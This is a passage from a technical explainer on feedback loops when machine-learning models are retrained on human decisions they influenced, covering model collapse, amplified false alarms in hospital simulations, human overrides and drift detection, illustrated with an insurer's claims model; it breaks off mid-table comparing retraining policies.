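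The two-update method also requires that practice, and how strongly adjusters follow the advice, stay constant. If practice had risen from 70 to 72 percent before the last update, the third model would pay 67.2 percent. The insurer would then calculate p = 0.2 and a practice of 80 percent, although the true values are 0.4 and 72 percent. A change in how strongly adjusters follow the advice would distort the result similarly. Hardt's formula also doesn't account for sampling error. With 1,000 leak claims a round, chance alone typically moves the percentage by about 1.5 points, which is large compared with the 2.4-point change the method depends on.

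Some of the theory still holds when the signal and the loop vary over time. Hardt proves that the influence of the starting model fades if the factor b / (1 + λ) always stays below a fixed limit under 1. The predictions settle if the signal and the loop do, and follow a repeating cycle if the signal and the loop vary with the seasons. If they vary in no regular way, the predictions may never settle into a fixed value or a cycle.

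Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, analyse retraining when outside change and the model's influence both affect the data. A share α of the data comes from a source that may change over time but that the model cannot affect, and the rest responds to the model. Here α corresponds to p, and each retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable point by at most (1 − α)εβ/γ. The stable point also moves, so the remaining error depends on how far it moves each round. For the insurer, this reasoning puts the model d / p behind practice just before each retraining, which is the lag formula plus one more round of movement.

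They also ran simulations based on the credit records of 30,000 people, measuring how close each model came to the performance of the stable model at that moment. Models came closer if the outside share of the data shrank quickly when that part varied at random, but if it remained large when that part stayed fixed. The random case is not a reason to let the human share shrink, because a model with p = 0 is perfectly stable but doesn't reflect practice at all.

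### A small bias in every round

The lag formula assumes that each model reproduces the percentages in its labels exactly. Taori and Hashimoto allow each newly fitted model to add a bias of up to δ to whatever bias its training data already had. In their set-up, every round adds m examples that people labelled and k that the latest model labelled (their m is a count, not the insurer's percentage). They proved that the total bias never exceeds

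((m + k) / m) × δ

The human share of the new examples is p = m / (m + k), so this limit is δ / p. The insurer's formula gives the same result. All of this round's bias counts, a fraction 1 − p of last round's remains, and (1 − p)² of the one before that, so the total is δ + (1 − p)δ + (1 − p)²δ + … = δ / p. With p = 0.04, a bias of one point per round can build up to 25 points. The proof assumes that the cases and the human labellers stay the same and that the per-round bias does not increase as the data grow.

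Taori and Hashimoto tested the limit on image classifiers. They ran 90 rounds of retraining on a set of pictures, half of which showed dogs. The share of pictures that the model called dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80 percent of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labelled 50 percent. Accuracy improved in both cases because the training set grew tenfold.

The results were much worse in a task with a large initial bias. The researchers used pictures of activities, such as cooking, in which about 70 percent of the people were labelled as women. The first model predicted "female" 90 percent of the time. After 16 rounds of retraining, this rose to 97 percent when the model supplied 80 percent of the new labels, and to 95 percent when it supplied half. For activities with mostly male labels, the model came to predict "male" more often. The theoretical limit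 was uninformative here, because a per-round bias of 20 points puts it above 100 percent.

These results differ partly because the models turn uncertainty into answers in different ways. Taori and Hashimoto imagine pictures of female health workers who could be either doctors or nurses, with twice as many nurses in the data. A model that always picks the likelier answer labels all of them nurses, and those labels go into the next training set. A model that labels a random two thirds of the pictures "nurse" and the rest "doctor" keeps the ratio at two to one.

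They found the same contrast in language models, where they counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. After 13 rounds in which the model wrote 80 percent of the new examples, models that sampled words according to their probabilities rose from 0.4 quotation marks per text to 0.6. Models that searched for the single most likely text rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which was above the theoretical limit. Training these models for five times as long, until they nearly memorised their data, lowered the final count to 0.8 but made them far worse at predicting new text.

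The insurer's model sorts claims by a cut-off, so it always picks the likelier answer. Suppose it cannot tell small leaks apart and pays them all, while adjusters now want to investigate 90 percent of them. If the model's advice changes the adjusters' decision in 60 percent of disagreements, only 36 percent of the new labels will be "investigate". That is below half, so the next model will again pay every small leak, and so will every later one. The lag formula would have predicted that half the error disappears in 1.4 rounds. For retraining to correct the model, p × 90 must exceed 50, which requires a human share p above about 56 percent. The insurer can also prevent the problem by using the model's estimated probabilities, instead of the cut-off, to choose which claims to investigate, so that the labels keep roughly the right proportions.

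### Model collapse

The best-known warnings about training on machine output concern *generative models*, which produce whole texts or images. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define *model collapse* as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. The models first lose rare cases and later produce output that hardly resembles the original data.

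Shumailov and colleagues identify three sources of error: samples are finite, models may be too simple for the data, and training procedures are imperfect. Finite samples alone are enough to cause harm. If something occurs once in 10,000 texts and a model generates 10,000 texts for its successor, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains it. A successor trained only on those texts cannot recover what is missing.

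Their main theorem is that when a bell curve is repeatedly fitted to samples from the previous curve, its width shrinks to zero and its expected distance from the original data grows without limit. In an experiment, they trained a small language model on encyclopedia text, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. Without any of the original text, later models were noticeably worse, although they still learned part of the task. When each generation also received a random 10 percent of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

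An insurer's copying model is better protected in one respect, because it produces only the labels and customers keep sending in unusual claims. Unusual decisions can still disappear, though. If only one adjuster recognised a certain kind of forged invoice, her decisions may drop out of the labels while the invoices keep arriving.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that these experiments threw away most or all of the old data, which real developers usually keep. They trained series of small language models on children's stories, either replacing the stories with the latest model's output each time or adding that output to everything collected so far. Later models got worse with replacement, but their error stayed level or fell with accumulation. Models of molecules behaved similarly. Image models still got slightly worse with accumulation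 and stopped producing details such as glasses, but declined much more slowly than with replacement.

For a simple statistical model, linear regression, the group calculated the difference exactly. Let E be the squared error that one round of random noise causes. If the data are replaced, the error after n rounds is n × E. If they accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the data, so its noise contributes E / i². The total is

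E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E. After ten rounds the errors are 10E and 1.55E. More data alone does not explain this. When the researchers replaced the old data with an equally large set of purely machine-made data, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

This result concerns closeness to the original data. An insurer that keeps all its old files and adds only machine-made labels might avoid collapse indefinitely, but it would never learn that practice had changed. Keeping everything can even make a change harder to learn. According to Hardt's calculation, if a constant share p of each new batch is real and nothing is deleted, the original error shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−p) after t rounds. Suppose the insurer has 12 rounds' worth of old labels when practice changes. With p = 0.4, halving the error takes about 57 rounds,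 compared with 1.4 if the insurer trains on each new batch alone. With p = 0.04, halving it while keeping everything would take more than 400 million rounds.

Part of the dispute since then has been about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that people misunderstand the term, read 28 studies and found eight definitions. Two groups looked at the same graph, in which a model's error doubled and then levelled off. One called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other denied it because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that in the bell-curve theorem the distance grows because the centre of the curve wanders at random, not because rare cases are lost. They expect that average error will not explode if developers accumulate real and machine-made data, but that models will lose some rare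 cases, though they could not say how many or how fast.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the real share of the data approaches zero, under standard statistical assumptions and with large enough samples. It also constructs cases outside those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues against judging retraining by the average of many runs, since a developer normally carries out only one series of retrainings.

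By 2026 researchers broadly agreed that training only on the latest machine output is harmful. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable in that case and recovery nearly impossible, but reports several studies in which accumulating real data reduced the problem. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that the definition of collapse still varies. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the outcome also depends on how good the first model was, how much real data remains and how the sample size changes.

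The main open question is how much human data is enough. Hardt proves that any constant human share is enough if the model fits the new mixture exactly and the human source stays the same. The share may even shrink, if it does so slowly. Successive shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove the whole error, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of it permanently. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), by contrast, reports evidence that small fixed shares are not enough, and calculates that developers need more human data than earlier work implied.

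The two positions are probably compatible. Hardt's proof assumes unlimited data and perfect fitting, so no round of retraining adds error. Real training adds errors, which build up when the human share is small. An insurer's model with p = 0.04 should therefore follow practice eventually, but with a large lasting error if each round is even slightly biased.

### Errors that run in one direction

The reassuring results about accumulation depend on errors being random, so that they partly cancel. If each of the insurer's models adds a random error of typical size e, the errors build up to e / √(1 − (1 − p)²), which is 3.6 times e when p = 0.04. A bias of the same size that always points the same way builds up to 25 times e. When p = 0.4, the random errors build up to 1.25 times e and the bias to 2.5 times e.

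Accumulating data without new human labels does not stop a constant bias either. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression, the error from round i enters the model with weight 1/i. Random errors then add up to a limited total, but equal errors in the same direction add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly without limit. The total is 2.9 times a single round's error after 10 rounds and 5.2 times after 100. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds a systematic error of this kind in image generators, even with fresh real data in each round. An approximation they use, called truncation, is enough by itself to move successive models steadily away from the real data.

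Human corrections can also push the labels in one direction when people review only one kind of decision. Suppose the model marks 2,000 of 10,000 claims "investigate" and pays the rest automatically. Adjusters who read all 10,000 would pay 100 of the 2,000 and investigate 100 of the other 8,000, so the total would stay at 2,000. But they read only the 2,000, so they pay 100 of those and miss the 100 they would have investigated among the automatic payments. The new labels therefore contain 1,900 investigations. If each new model reproduces the share of investigations in its latest labels and adjusters again pay 5 percent of the claims they read, the model marks fewer than 1,000 claims after 14 rounds. A calculation based on the average human share would have predicted no change, because the adjusters' standards stayed the same.

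## Judging whether people's corrections keep the system accurate

The human share measures how much independent judgement goes into the labels, but not whether that judgement is good. A successor trained on adjusters' decisions should be more accurate if they overrule the model mostly when it is wrong. It will probably be worse if they accept the model's mistakes or replace its correct answers with wrong ones.

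Two groups of researchers reached nearly opposite results on whether people's corrections keep a retrained system accurate. In one group's simulations, retraining ruined a hospital model. In the other group's experiment, people improved on poor advice so much that a bad model would have become a good one within a few rounds of retraining. The main difference is that the first group assumed how people respond to bad advice, while the second observed it.

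### When people accept every false alarm

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts death for a patient who would survive with treatment, doctors who trust it may switch to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure. The patient then dies, and the hospital records a death as the label, which makes the false alarm, or *false positive*, look like a correct prediction. If the model instead misses a patient who will die whatever the doctors do, they treat the patient, who still dies, and the label is correct.

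At the insurer, mistakes in both directions can become labels, because the label is the adjuster's decision itself.

The researchers used records of 31,269 stays of more than 48 hours at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. About 10 percent of the patients died. No doctor saw the model's predictions. Instead, a program altered the records as if doctors had acted on them:

1. The current model predicts death or survival for each patient in a new batch.
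2. If it predicts death for a patient who survived, the program changes the label to "died" with a fixed probability, which represents the doctors' trust in the model.
3. All other labels stay as they are.
4. The program updates the model using the altered labels.
5. It resets the *threshold*, the risk score above which the model predicts death, to bring the false positive rate back to a chosen level. This rate is the share of survivors for whom the model predicts death.

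The researchers then tested each model on patients whose labels the program had not affected. In their main test, the false positive rate started at 20 percent and kept rising over 50 updates, although the program reset the threshold at each update. The AUC (area under the curve), the usual measure of a model's quality, stayed about the same.

The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the model ranks every patient who died above every patient who survived. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so moving the threshold doesn't change it.

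A model's true false positive rate can rise while the measured rate stays the same. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients would survive and 100 would die. The model predicts death for 180 of the 900, a false positive rate of 20 percent. The doctors trust it completely, so the hospital records 180 extra deaths and only 720 survivors. The developers then reset the threshold so that the model flags 20 percent of the recorded survivors, or 144 of the 720. If the ranking has not changed, the new threshold also flags patients like the original 180, because their scores were higher. In the next 1,000 patients, the model raises 324 false alarms, which is 36 percent of those who would survive. The developers still measure 20 percent, and the AUC has not changed.

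If a share a of the false alarms become labels and the current false positive rate is f, the same reasoning gives

next f = 0.2 + 0.8·a·f

| Share of false alarms that become labels | False positive rate after one update | After five updates | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 30% | 38% | 38% |
| 90% | 34% | 61% | 71% |
| 100% | 36% | 74% | 100% |

These figures assume that the developers set the threshold using only the newest labels. Adam and colleagues also used the older records, which slows the rise. Keeping the original threshold made things worse in their simulation, probably because training on extra deaths also raises the model's risk scores.

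The damage sometimes shows up in the AUC. The main test used a logistic regression, which adds up weighted patient measurements. When the researchers used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the feedback loop lowered the AUC. They trained one random forest on the earliest records and never updated it. It did much worse than a forest updated every year with correct labels, but better than one updated every year with labels that included the adopted false alarms. A hospital whose labels included these false alarms would lose more accuracy by retraining the model than by leaving it alone.

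### Which choices slow the damage

The update method that works best when only the patients or the records change can be among the worst when there is a feedback loop. Earlier research on the same hospital recommended refitting on the past year alone, because this adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, only a single small adjustment based on the latest batch did worse than this method. Updates that also used the original records, from before the model could influence them, increased false positives the least.

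Scepticism among doctors helped a lot. The false positive rate rose more slowly when they adopted only 50 to 90 percent of the model's false alarms. Varying the doctors' own false alarm rate from 1 to 20 percent made little difference. The researchers also simulated doctors who trust the model less as its false positive rate rises. This worked for one kind of model but not for the random forest. The simulated doctors judged the model by its performance on the original records, where the random forest's rising threshold produced fewer false alarms, so they trusted it more while it was getting worse for new patients.

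A second paper by Adam, Chang and colleagues, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), tested what developers can do about this. It used neural networks and added two public datasets, one on incomes and one on credit risk. Nearly all these experiments assume that every false alarm becomes a label.

**Thresholds.** Developers often choose the threshold with the highest *F1 score*, which balances the share of real cases a model catches against the share of its alarms that are right. On the hospital data, this gave a false positive rate of 0.19. A more cautious threshold, with a rate of 0.09, had a slightly lower F1 score at first. But after 2002 the cautious model ranked patients better on average, and with the larger of the two networks tested, it eventually had a better F1 score too. The researchers suggest simulating several rounds of updates on past data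 and choosing the threshold that does best over the whole series. If there is too little data for that, they suggest the threshold with the fewest false alarms among those doctors find acceptable.

In one experiment, a model had a false positive rate of 20 percent, and simulated reviewers corrected a random half of its false alarms before they became training labels. A second model used a stricter threshold that lowered the rate to 10 percent, but all of its false alarms became labels. Both started with about the same number of wrong labels, yet the first model deteriorated considerably less. The random corrections removed some of its confident mistakes, whereas the stricter threshold removed only borderline ones and left the most confident mistakes in the data. Human review may therefore help more than making the model more cautious, provided that reviewers also catch confident mistakes.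 Real reviewers may do this less often than the simulated ones, because a confident wrong answer is probably harder to doubt.

**Model size.** Larger models can fit more complicated patterns, including patterns in the previous model's mistakes. With a false positive rate of 20 percent, logistic regression deteriorated much less than networks with several layers. With a rate of 10 percent, there was no clear difference. Without a feedback loop, the largest network beat logistic regression once it had enough data, so the insurer would lose some accuracy by choosing logistic regression for safety. Two standard ways of restraining a large network also reduced the damage substantially. *Weight decay* penalises large internal numbers, and *dropout* switches off random parts of the network during training.

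How often developers updated the model made no significant difference if they kept all the old data. If they trained only on a moving window of recent cases, frequent updates did more harm, because the window soon contained only data that the model had influenced. The insurer can therefore retrain monthly without much extra risk from this kind of loop if it keeps its early files, although keeping them also makes the model slower to adapt to a real change in practice.

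### Throwing out suspect labels

A hospital that knows some recorded deaths began as false alarms could try to remove them before retraining. In the 2020 simulation by Adam and colleagues, the simplest method worked best. It discarded every new case for which the model had predicted death, and did almost as well as knowing exactly which labels were wrong. Estimating the number of false deaths from the rise in the overall death rate, then removing that many recorded deaths at random, worked nearly as well. Removing the cases about which the model was least confident did worse than removing cases at random.

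More elaborate methods were disappointing. The 2022 paper includes techniques that estimate whether each example helps or harms the model, but on the income data they found fewer of the wrong labels than the simple confidence rule did. On the credit data, no method did better than chance. The techniques that estimate each example's effect can find labels that are wrong at random, but a model's own mistakes follow a pattern that fits its successor's predictions. On the hospital data, discarding all predicted deaths again worked best. Giving less weight to examples that conflict with a clean test sample came second, but it slowed learning when there was no feedback loop.

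Discarding also causes a problem for the insurer. If it drops every claim that the model marked "investigate", the only new investigations in its training data are those the model didn't recommend. The model can then never learn that a new rule has made some of its usual investigations unnecessary. Discarding predicted deaths also improved the AUC on the hospital data when there was no loop, so its success there may not carry over to other data. An insurer that logs which decisions the model assisted can separate them from the unassisted ones instead of guessing.

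Adam and colleagues also propose a test for the loop itself, which compares the share of recorded positive cases that the model predicted before and after it went into use. In the example with 1,000 patients, suppose the model originally flagged 60 of the 100 who died. Once the 180 false alarms have become deaths, it appears to have predicted 240 of 280, and its success rate rises from 60 to 86 percent. For the insurer, such a jump would show that the model is influencing the labels, but not whether the influence is bad. The model may now be catching fraud that adjusters used to miss, which leads them to investigate more of the claims it marks.

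In a *silent trial*, a hospital runs a model on current patients without showing anyone the results. This measures how accurate the model is before anyone reacts to it, so the trial cannot reveal the problem.

These results describe a worst case, as Adam and colleagues acknowledge. They show what happens if people adopt a model's errors, but not how often people do. In real hospitals, retraining can also have the opposite effect and make a model warn less. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a program that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. If doctors respond with fluids and drugs and the blood pressure stays up, a correct warning looks like a false alarm, and retraining on that record would teach the model to warn less. The 2022 paper deliberately leaves this effect out. In a hospital where both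 effects occur, the errors could offset each other, so a steady alarm rate wouldn't show that the model is still accurate.

### When people improve on the advice

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, measured how people use advice of different quality. They consider a company that cannot afford to establish the right answers, so it trains each model on decisions that people made with the previous model's help. Whether the models improve depends on how good people's answers are when they use a model, compared with the model's answers alone. The paper plots this as a curve, with the quality of the model's answers on the horizontal axis and the quality of people's answers on the vertical axis. The two are equal along a diagonal line.

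If each new model copies the assisted answers perfectly, its score equals theirs. The curve's height at the first model's score on the horizontal axis is the score of the assisted answers, and therefore of the second model. Moving across from that point to the diagonal gives the second model's position on the horizontal axis, where the curve's height is the third model's score, and so on. Each model is better than the last where the curve lies above the diagonal, because people improve on the model's answers, and worse where the curve lies below it, because people make the answers worse. The process settles at a stable point where the curve meets the diagonal, and there may be several such points with very different scores.

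To draw part of this curve, the researchers needed a task with a known best answer. They chose a packing puzzle with 18 items, each with a weight and a value. Participants had three minutes to choose the most valuable set that stayed within a weight limit. A computer can find the best possible set, so the researchers could score each answer as a percentage of the best value. They recruited 1,408 people in the United Kingdom, who each solved ten puzzles, and analysed data from 1,289 of them after excluding those who had reloaded the page or used the browser's back button. Some people worked alone, while others saw suggestions from one of six models, whose average scores were 72, 80, 84, 88, 90 and 92 percent.

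The weakest model scored 72 percent, and people working with it scored 89.4 percent. People working with the best model scored 92.6 percent, half a point higher than the model itself, but that difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the process would settle near 92 percent from any starting point in the range they tested.

A straight line through the first and last results gives a rough estimate of how quickly retraining changes the model's score. On that line, people's scores rise by only 0.16 points for each point the model improves. A company that started with the 72 percent model would have one scoring about 89 percent after the first retraining and about 92 percent after the second. The small slope also limits the harm from imperfect copying. If every new model scored 2 points below its labels, the process would settle about 2.4 points lower.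 If people followed the advice so closely that their scores rose by 0.9 points for each point the model improved, the same loss would lower the result by 20 points.

The good result reflects the participants' ability as much as the retraining, because people working without advice already scored 90.9 percent. Those who saw the weakest model's advice scored slightly lower, although the difference could be chance. They seem to have solved the puzzles largely by themselves. The whole process would end less than two percentage points above people's score without advice, so its main benefit is to bring a bad model up to the human level.

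Paying people more did not improve their scores. Those without a bonus scored 89.7 percent, and those offered 2, 10 or 20 pence for every percentage point above 70 scored between 88.6 and 90 percent. The researchers varied the bonuses only for people working without a machine's advice, so higher pay might still affect how carefully people check that advice.

People also rejected good advice. The screen showed the value of the suggested set next to the value of their own, so they could have submitted whichever was higher. As the models improved, more people followed their suggestions, but those who did not were increasingly likely to submit something worse. If everyone had chosen the better of the two answers, the curve would have been higher, by a margin that grew as the models improved, and the process would have settled at a better point.

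Sühr and colleagues inferred how the loop would behave from one round of experiments and never ran it. They trained all six models on perfect solutions instead of people's answers, to avoid repeating the experiment for each new model. A model trained on people's packing would make more humanlike mistakes, which people might find harder to notice. People can also react differently to two models with the same score, so the results of actual retraining might not follow the curve. By a second measure, the share of puzzles that people solved perfectly, people also improved on every model, but there was no stable point in the range tested.

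### Why one average score is not enough

The packing puzzle is unusual because an answer is hard to find but very easy to check, and participants still overrode good suggestions with worse ones. An adjuster has no display showing whether it is better to pay a claim or investigate it. Doctors and adjusters may therefore correct fewer errors than the participants did, though surely more than zero, the rate assumed for false alarms in the hospital simulations.

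The hospital example also shows a weakness in the curve. If the first model misses 40 of the 100 deaths and raises 180 false alarms, it is wrong about 220 of 1,000 patients. The hospital records the missed deaths correctly, so its labels contain only 180 errors, fewer than the model made, and the curve predicts improvement. Yet the next model raises 324 false alarms, more than the first model's total errors. The prediction fails because the curve is based on a model that copies its labels perfectly. A real model can't fully separate the patients who die from those who survive, and the labels that remain wrong all push it toward false alarms. Anyone who checks whether people's corrections help should therefore count false alarms and misses separately.

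### When overrides block a model's own correction

People can also do harm by correcting a model that would have improved on its own. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. In *Feedback Loops in Machine Learning*, Bauer, Heigl and colleagues (2024) used existing data to simulate a series of such decisions with a model that kept learning from the outcomes. Continuous updating could reduce discrimination and improve the lender's results over time. But people with the power to override the model could hinder this self-correction, and could even make an initially unbiased model discriminatory.

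Overrides can keep a model inaccurate without adding any false labels, because they can remove the cases from which it would have learned. Suppose a model underestimates how likely applicants from one district are to repay, but still approves a few of them. If the bank lends to those few and most repay, the next model rates the district higher. If a loan officer who distrusts the district rejects them, the bank never sees the repayments, and the next model continues to underestimate applicants from there.

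The result comes from a simulation, so it shows only that such harm is possible. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) offers some evidence about real lenders, citing a study in which most lenders' overrides were either no better than random or systematically favoured groups that already had an advantage. If that holds generally, a bank that trains its next model on overrides as though they were expert corrections would often teach it noise or prejudice.

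### Tests in working companies

Two recent deployments used staff corrections to improve a system, both with reported gains. At the Chinese delivery company SF Express, auditors decide appeals about who is liable for damaged parcels. For *Trace2Policy* (2026), Zha, Wang and colleagues recorded two expert auditors at work and had a language model turn their behaviour into written rules. A team then refined the rules over 22 days and 3,349 cases. The system gives auditors a reference answer, but an auditor still reviews every case, and the auditor's decision is treated as correct. When five or more similar errors accumulate, the system's designers revise one or two rules and test the change on old cases.

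The system agreed with the auditors on 77 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the set, compared with 72.7 percent for the language model it replaced. This comparison overstates the improvement, because auditors approve most appeals and a program that approved everything would have scored between 74.6 and 76.6 percent. On the cases that the team had held back for testing, the system beat that program by only 0.7 percentage points, although it also identified some of the rejections, which the program could not.

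The auditors can also see the reference answer, so a higher score may partly mean they defer to it more. Zha and colleagues describe the auditors' decisions as free ground truth. They also expect people to gradually stop reviewing cases the system is confident about, which would leave nobody to correct its mistakes in those cases.

In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 40 of Airbnb's customer-support agents comment on a language model's suggestions in more than 5,000 live cases. Besides choosing between two suggested replies, the agents said whether they would use one and why, rated the documents it was based on, and named any missing information. After retraining, the system's search found 70.8 percent of the relevant documents, up from 63.4 percent, and its replies scored 8 percent higher for helpfulness. Agents adopted its suggestions 4.5 percent more often.

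At Airbnb, human reviewers and a language model screened the agents' feedback by comparing their comments with what the agents then told customers. Filtering by a language model removed 14 percent of the examples for training the search and 35 percent of those for training the replies. Without this filtering, the search found only 67 percent of the relevant documents. Training on the replies that agents preferred made new replies more helpful but their citations less accurate. Restricting the data to replies that agents had also adopted restored the accuracy of the citations but made the replies somewhat less helpful. Retraining on a mixture of old and new feedback worked better than using new feedback alone, on both old and recent cases.

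The Airbnb agents gave the model information it lacked, such as a policy it had failed to find. But Airbnb tested its models largely on later feedback from the same programme, and compared a retrained system with a baseline instead of tracking a long series of retrained versions. Neither company's results can show whether staff corrections keep a model accurate over many rounds, because both rely heavily on the judgement of people who work with the model.

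### Checking the corrections against known answers

The insurer can find out whether its adjusters improve on the model by comparing both with a *reference set*, a group of cases with carefully established answers that it uses only for testing. It draws 1,000 recent claims at random from those on which adjusters saw the model's advice. The log records the model's output and the adjuster's final decision for each one. In the earlier experiment, adjusters disagreed with visible advice on 8 percent of claims, so there should be about 80 disagreements. Senior investigators then work out the right decision on those 80, without knowing which answer came from the adjuster and which from the model.

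There are only two possible decisions, so in every disagreement exactly one side is right. The results might look like this:

| What the adjuster did | Claims | Adjuster right | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated when the model advised paying | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Paid when the model advised investigating | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 50 | 30 |

The adjusters corrected 50 errors and introduced 30, a net gain of 20 correct decisions per 1,000 claims, or 2 percentage points. The margin of error is about 1.96 × √80, or 17.5 claims, so the true gain is probably between 0.3 and 3.8 points. On the curve, the assisted decisions lie slightly above the diagonal, so retraining on them should help a little if the new model copies them well.

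But the gain comes entirely from overrides in which adjusters investigated a claim against the model's advice. They were usually right in those cases, but usually wrong when they paid a claim against its advice. Thirty claims are too few to be sure of the second result, so the insurer should check more of them. If the pattern holds, the insurer could have a senior investigator decide such claims again before they enter the training data. It should not simply delete these overrides, because that would leave corrections in only one direction and push later models towards investigating more.

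Checking only the disagreements would miss the kind of error that caused the damage in the hospital simulations, where the doctors agreed with the model and both were wrong. The insurer therefore also needs to check a random sample of the 920 agreements. If the investigators check 200 of them and find 10 wrong, about 46 of the 920 are probably wrong, which is more than all the adjusters' mistaken overrides. The insurer should count how many of the wrong agreements are needless investigations and how many are mistaken payments, and see whether either number grows from one model to the next.

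It can run the same check on the claims where it hid the advice. Adjusters who see the advice may make better decisions than the model but worse ones than they would have made alone, as may have happened with the weakest model in the packing experiment. In that case, the unassisted decisions are the better training data.

Even after a favourable result, the insurer should repeat the comparison after each major retraining, because the value of overrides depends on the model whose decisions they replace. The adjusters who corrected 50 errors and introduced 30 might, with a better model, correct 25 and introduce 35, even if they work just as carefully. Once overrides introduce more errors than they correct, the insurer should use an override as a label only after someone has established the right answer for that case.

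## Choosing when to retrain and on which past decisions

When adjusters start to pay more claims than they did last year, the insurer needs to know why before it chooses its training data. The newest labels are the best ones to train on if a new rule changed the adjusters' decisions, but the worst if the model's advice changed them.

### Finding out what changed the decisions

A cause outside the model usually has a specific date. After a new guideline, for example, decisions should change within days in every team, including teams that don't use the model. Changes caused by the model appear when each team gets access to it, or when a new version with different advice is deployed.

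The insurer should also look at the claims on which it hid the model's advice. If unassisted decisions changed as much as assisted ones, an outside cause is more likely, although adjusters may also have picked up habits from the model.

The direction of the change helps too. Suppose the insurer compares two kinds of claim, using the model version that was in service when the change began:

| Kind of claim | Model pays | Adjusters paid before they had the model | Adjusters pay now, with advice | Adjusters pay now, without advice |
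|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small leaks | 80% | 60% | 72% | 61% |
| Storm damage | 40% | 55% | 46% | 54% |

Payments rose for leaks and fell for storm damage. In both cases the payment rate for assisted decisions moved 60 percent of the way towards the model's rate, while the rate for unassisted decisions hardly changed. A new rule would be unlikely to produce this pattern, and it would also have changed the last column. If the two kinds of claim are equally common, the overall payment rate rose only from 57.5 to 59 percent, so the insurer would not have seen the problem in its totals.

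The model version matters because a later version may have learned the new practice from the adjusters, which would raise agreement. A rule change and the model's advice can also affect decisions at the same time. The old model's advice may keep adjusters closer to the old practice, so their unassisted decisions change more than their assisted ones.

### Why drift detectors miss the model's influence

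A *drift detector* is a program that monitors incoming data and raises an alarm when the data change. Many detectors track the error rate, which for a copying model is the share of cases where the recorded decision differs from the model's output. In the insurer's experiment, the advice cut this rate from 20 to 8 percent of claims, so a detector that responds only to a rising error rate would not raise an alarm.

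Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, tested drift detectors on simulated data in which a prediction could make similar cases more common. DDM, which reacts to rising error, missed the model-caused drift in every scenario. ADWIN, which compares the averages of older and newer data, detected it reliably when it was strong enough, but would raise the same alarm for an outside change.

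Their alternative is an experiment that temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern, for example "yes" for cases with a low value of some feature and "no" for the rest. It swaps the two answers every 1,000 cases. If a kind of case keeps becoming more common when it receives a particular prediction, the prediction is probably the cause. The method gave false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs where the model caused no drift, and it failed on credit-card data with very few frauds. It also has to run before the feedback loop settles, because the data stop changing after that.

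Gower-Winter and colleagues used simulated or altered data because they knew of no real dataset with drift known to be caused by a model. Their method checks for changes in which cases arrive. The insurer can measure changes in adjusters' decisions by hiding advice at random, without deliberately giving anyone wrong advice.

Monitoring more statistics helps only partly. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) compares measures of change in the cases, in the labels for given cases, and in accuracy. Measures of the cases alone miss a change in how people label them if the cases themselves stay the same, and two changes with similar statistics may need different responses. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) recommend that when software reads tissue samples, the root cause be found first and retraining be treated as one possible response.

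### Leaving the model alone, or retraining on a schedule or a trigger

Leaving the model frozen takes the least work. Yousef and colleagues cite a study in which 91 percent of 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse over time, but some models continue to perform well. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (2026), Ma, Jia and Zhang fitted a score to a 2015 survey of American students and applied it unchanged to four later surveys. Its AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 up to 2023. Ma, Jia and Zhang also cite a study of suicide prediction covering 13.1 million later medical visits, in which redeveloping the model every year had no consistent advantage.

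Freezing the model makes most sense when the model caused the change in adjusters' decisions and the insurer has few decisions made without its help. A frozen model still influences adjusters, but it doesn't learn from the decisions it has influenced. For that reason, it did better than a retrained model in one of Adam and colleagues' hospital simulations.

If the insurer does retrain, it can follow a calendar or wait for a *trigger*, such as a rising error rate. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared these policies in 3,933 runs on simulated data, network attacks and loan defaults. The simulated streams had 10,000 cases, with a change starting halfway through, and each policy could retrain up to 5, 10 or 20 times. Accuracy after the change was as follows:

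| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Change back and forth every 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
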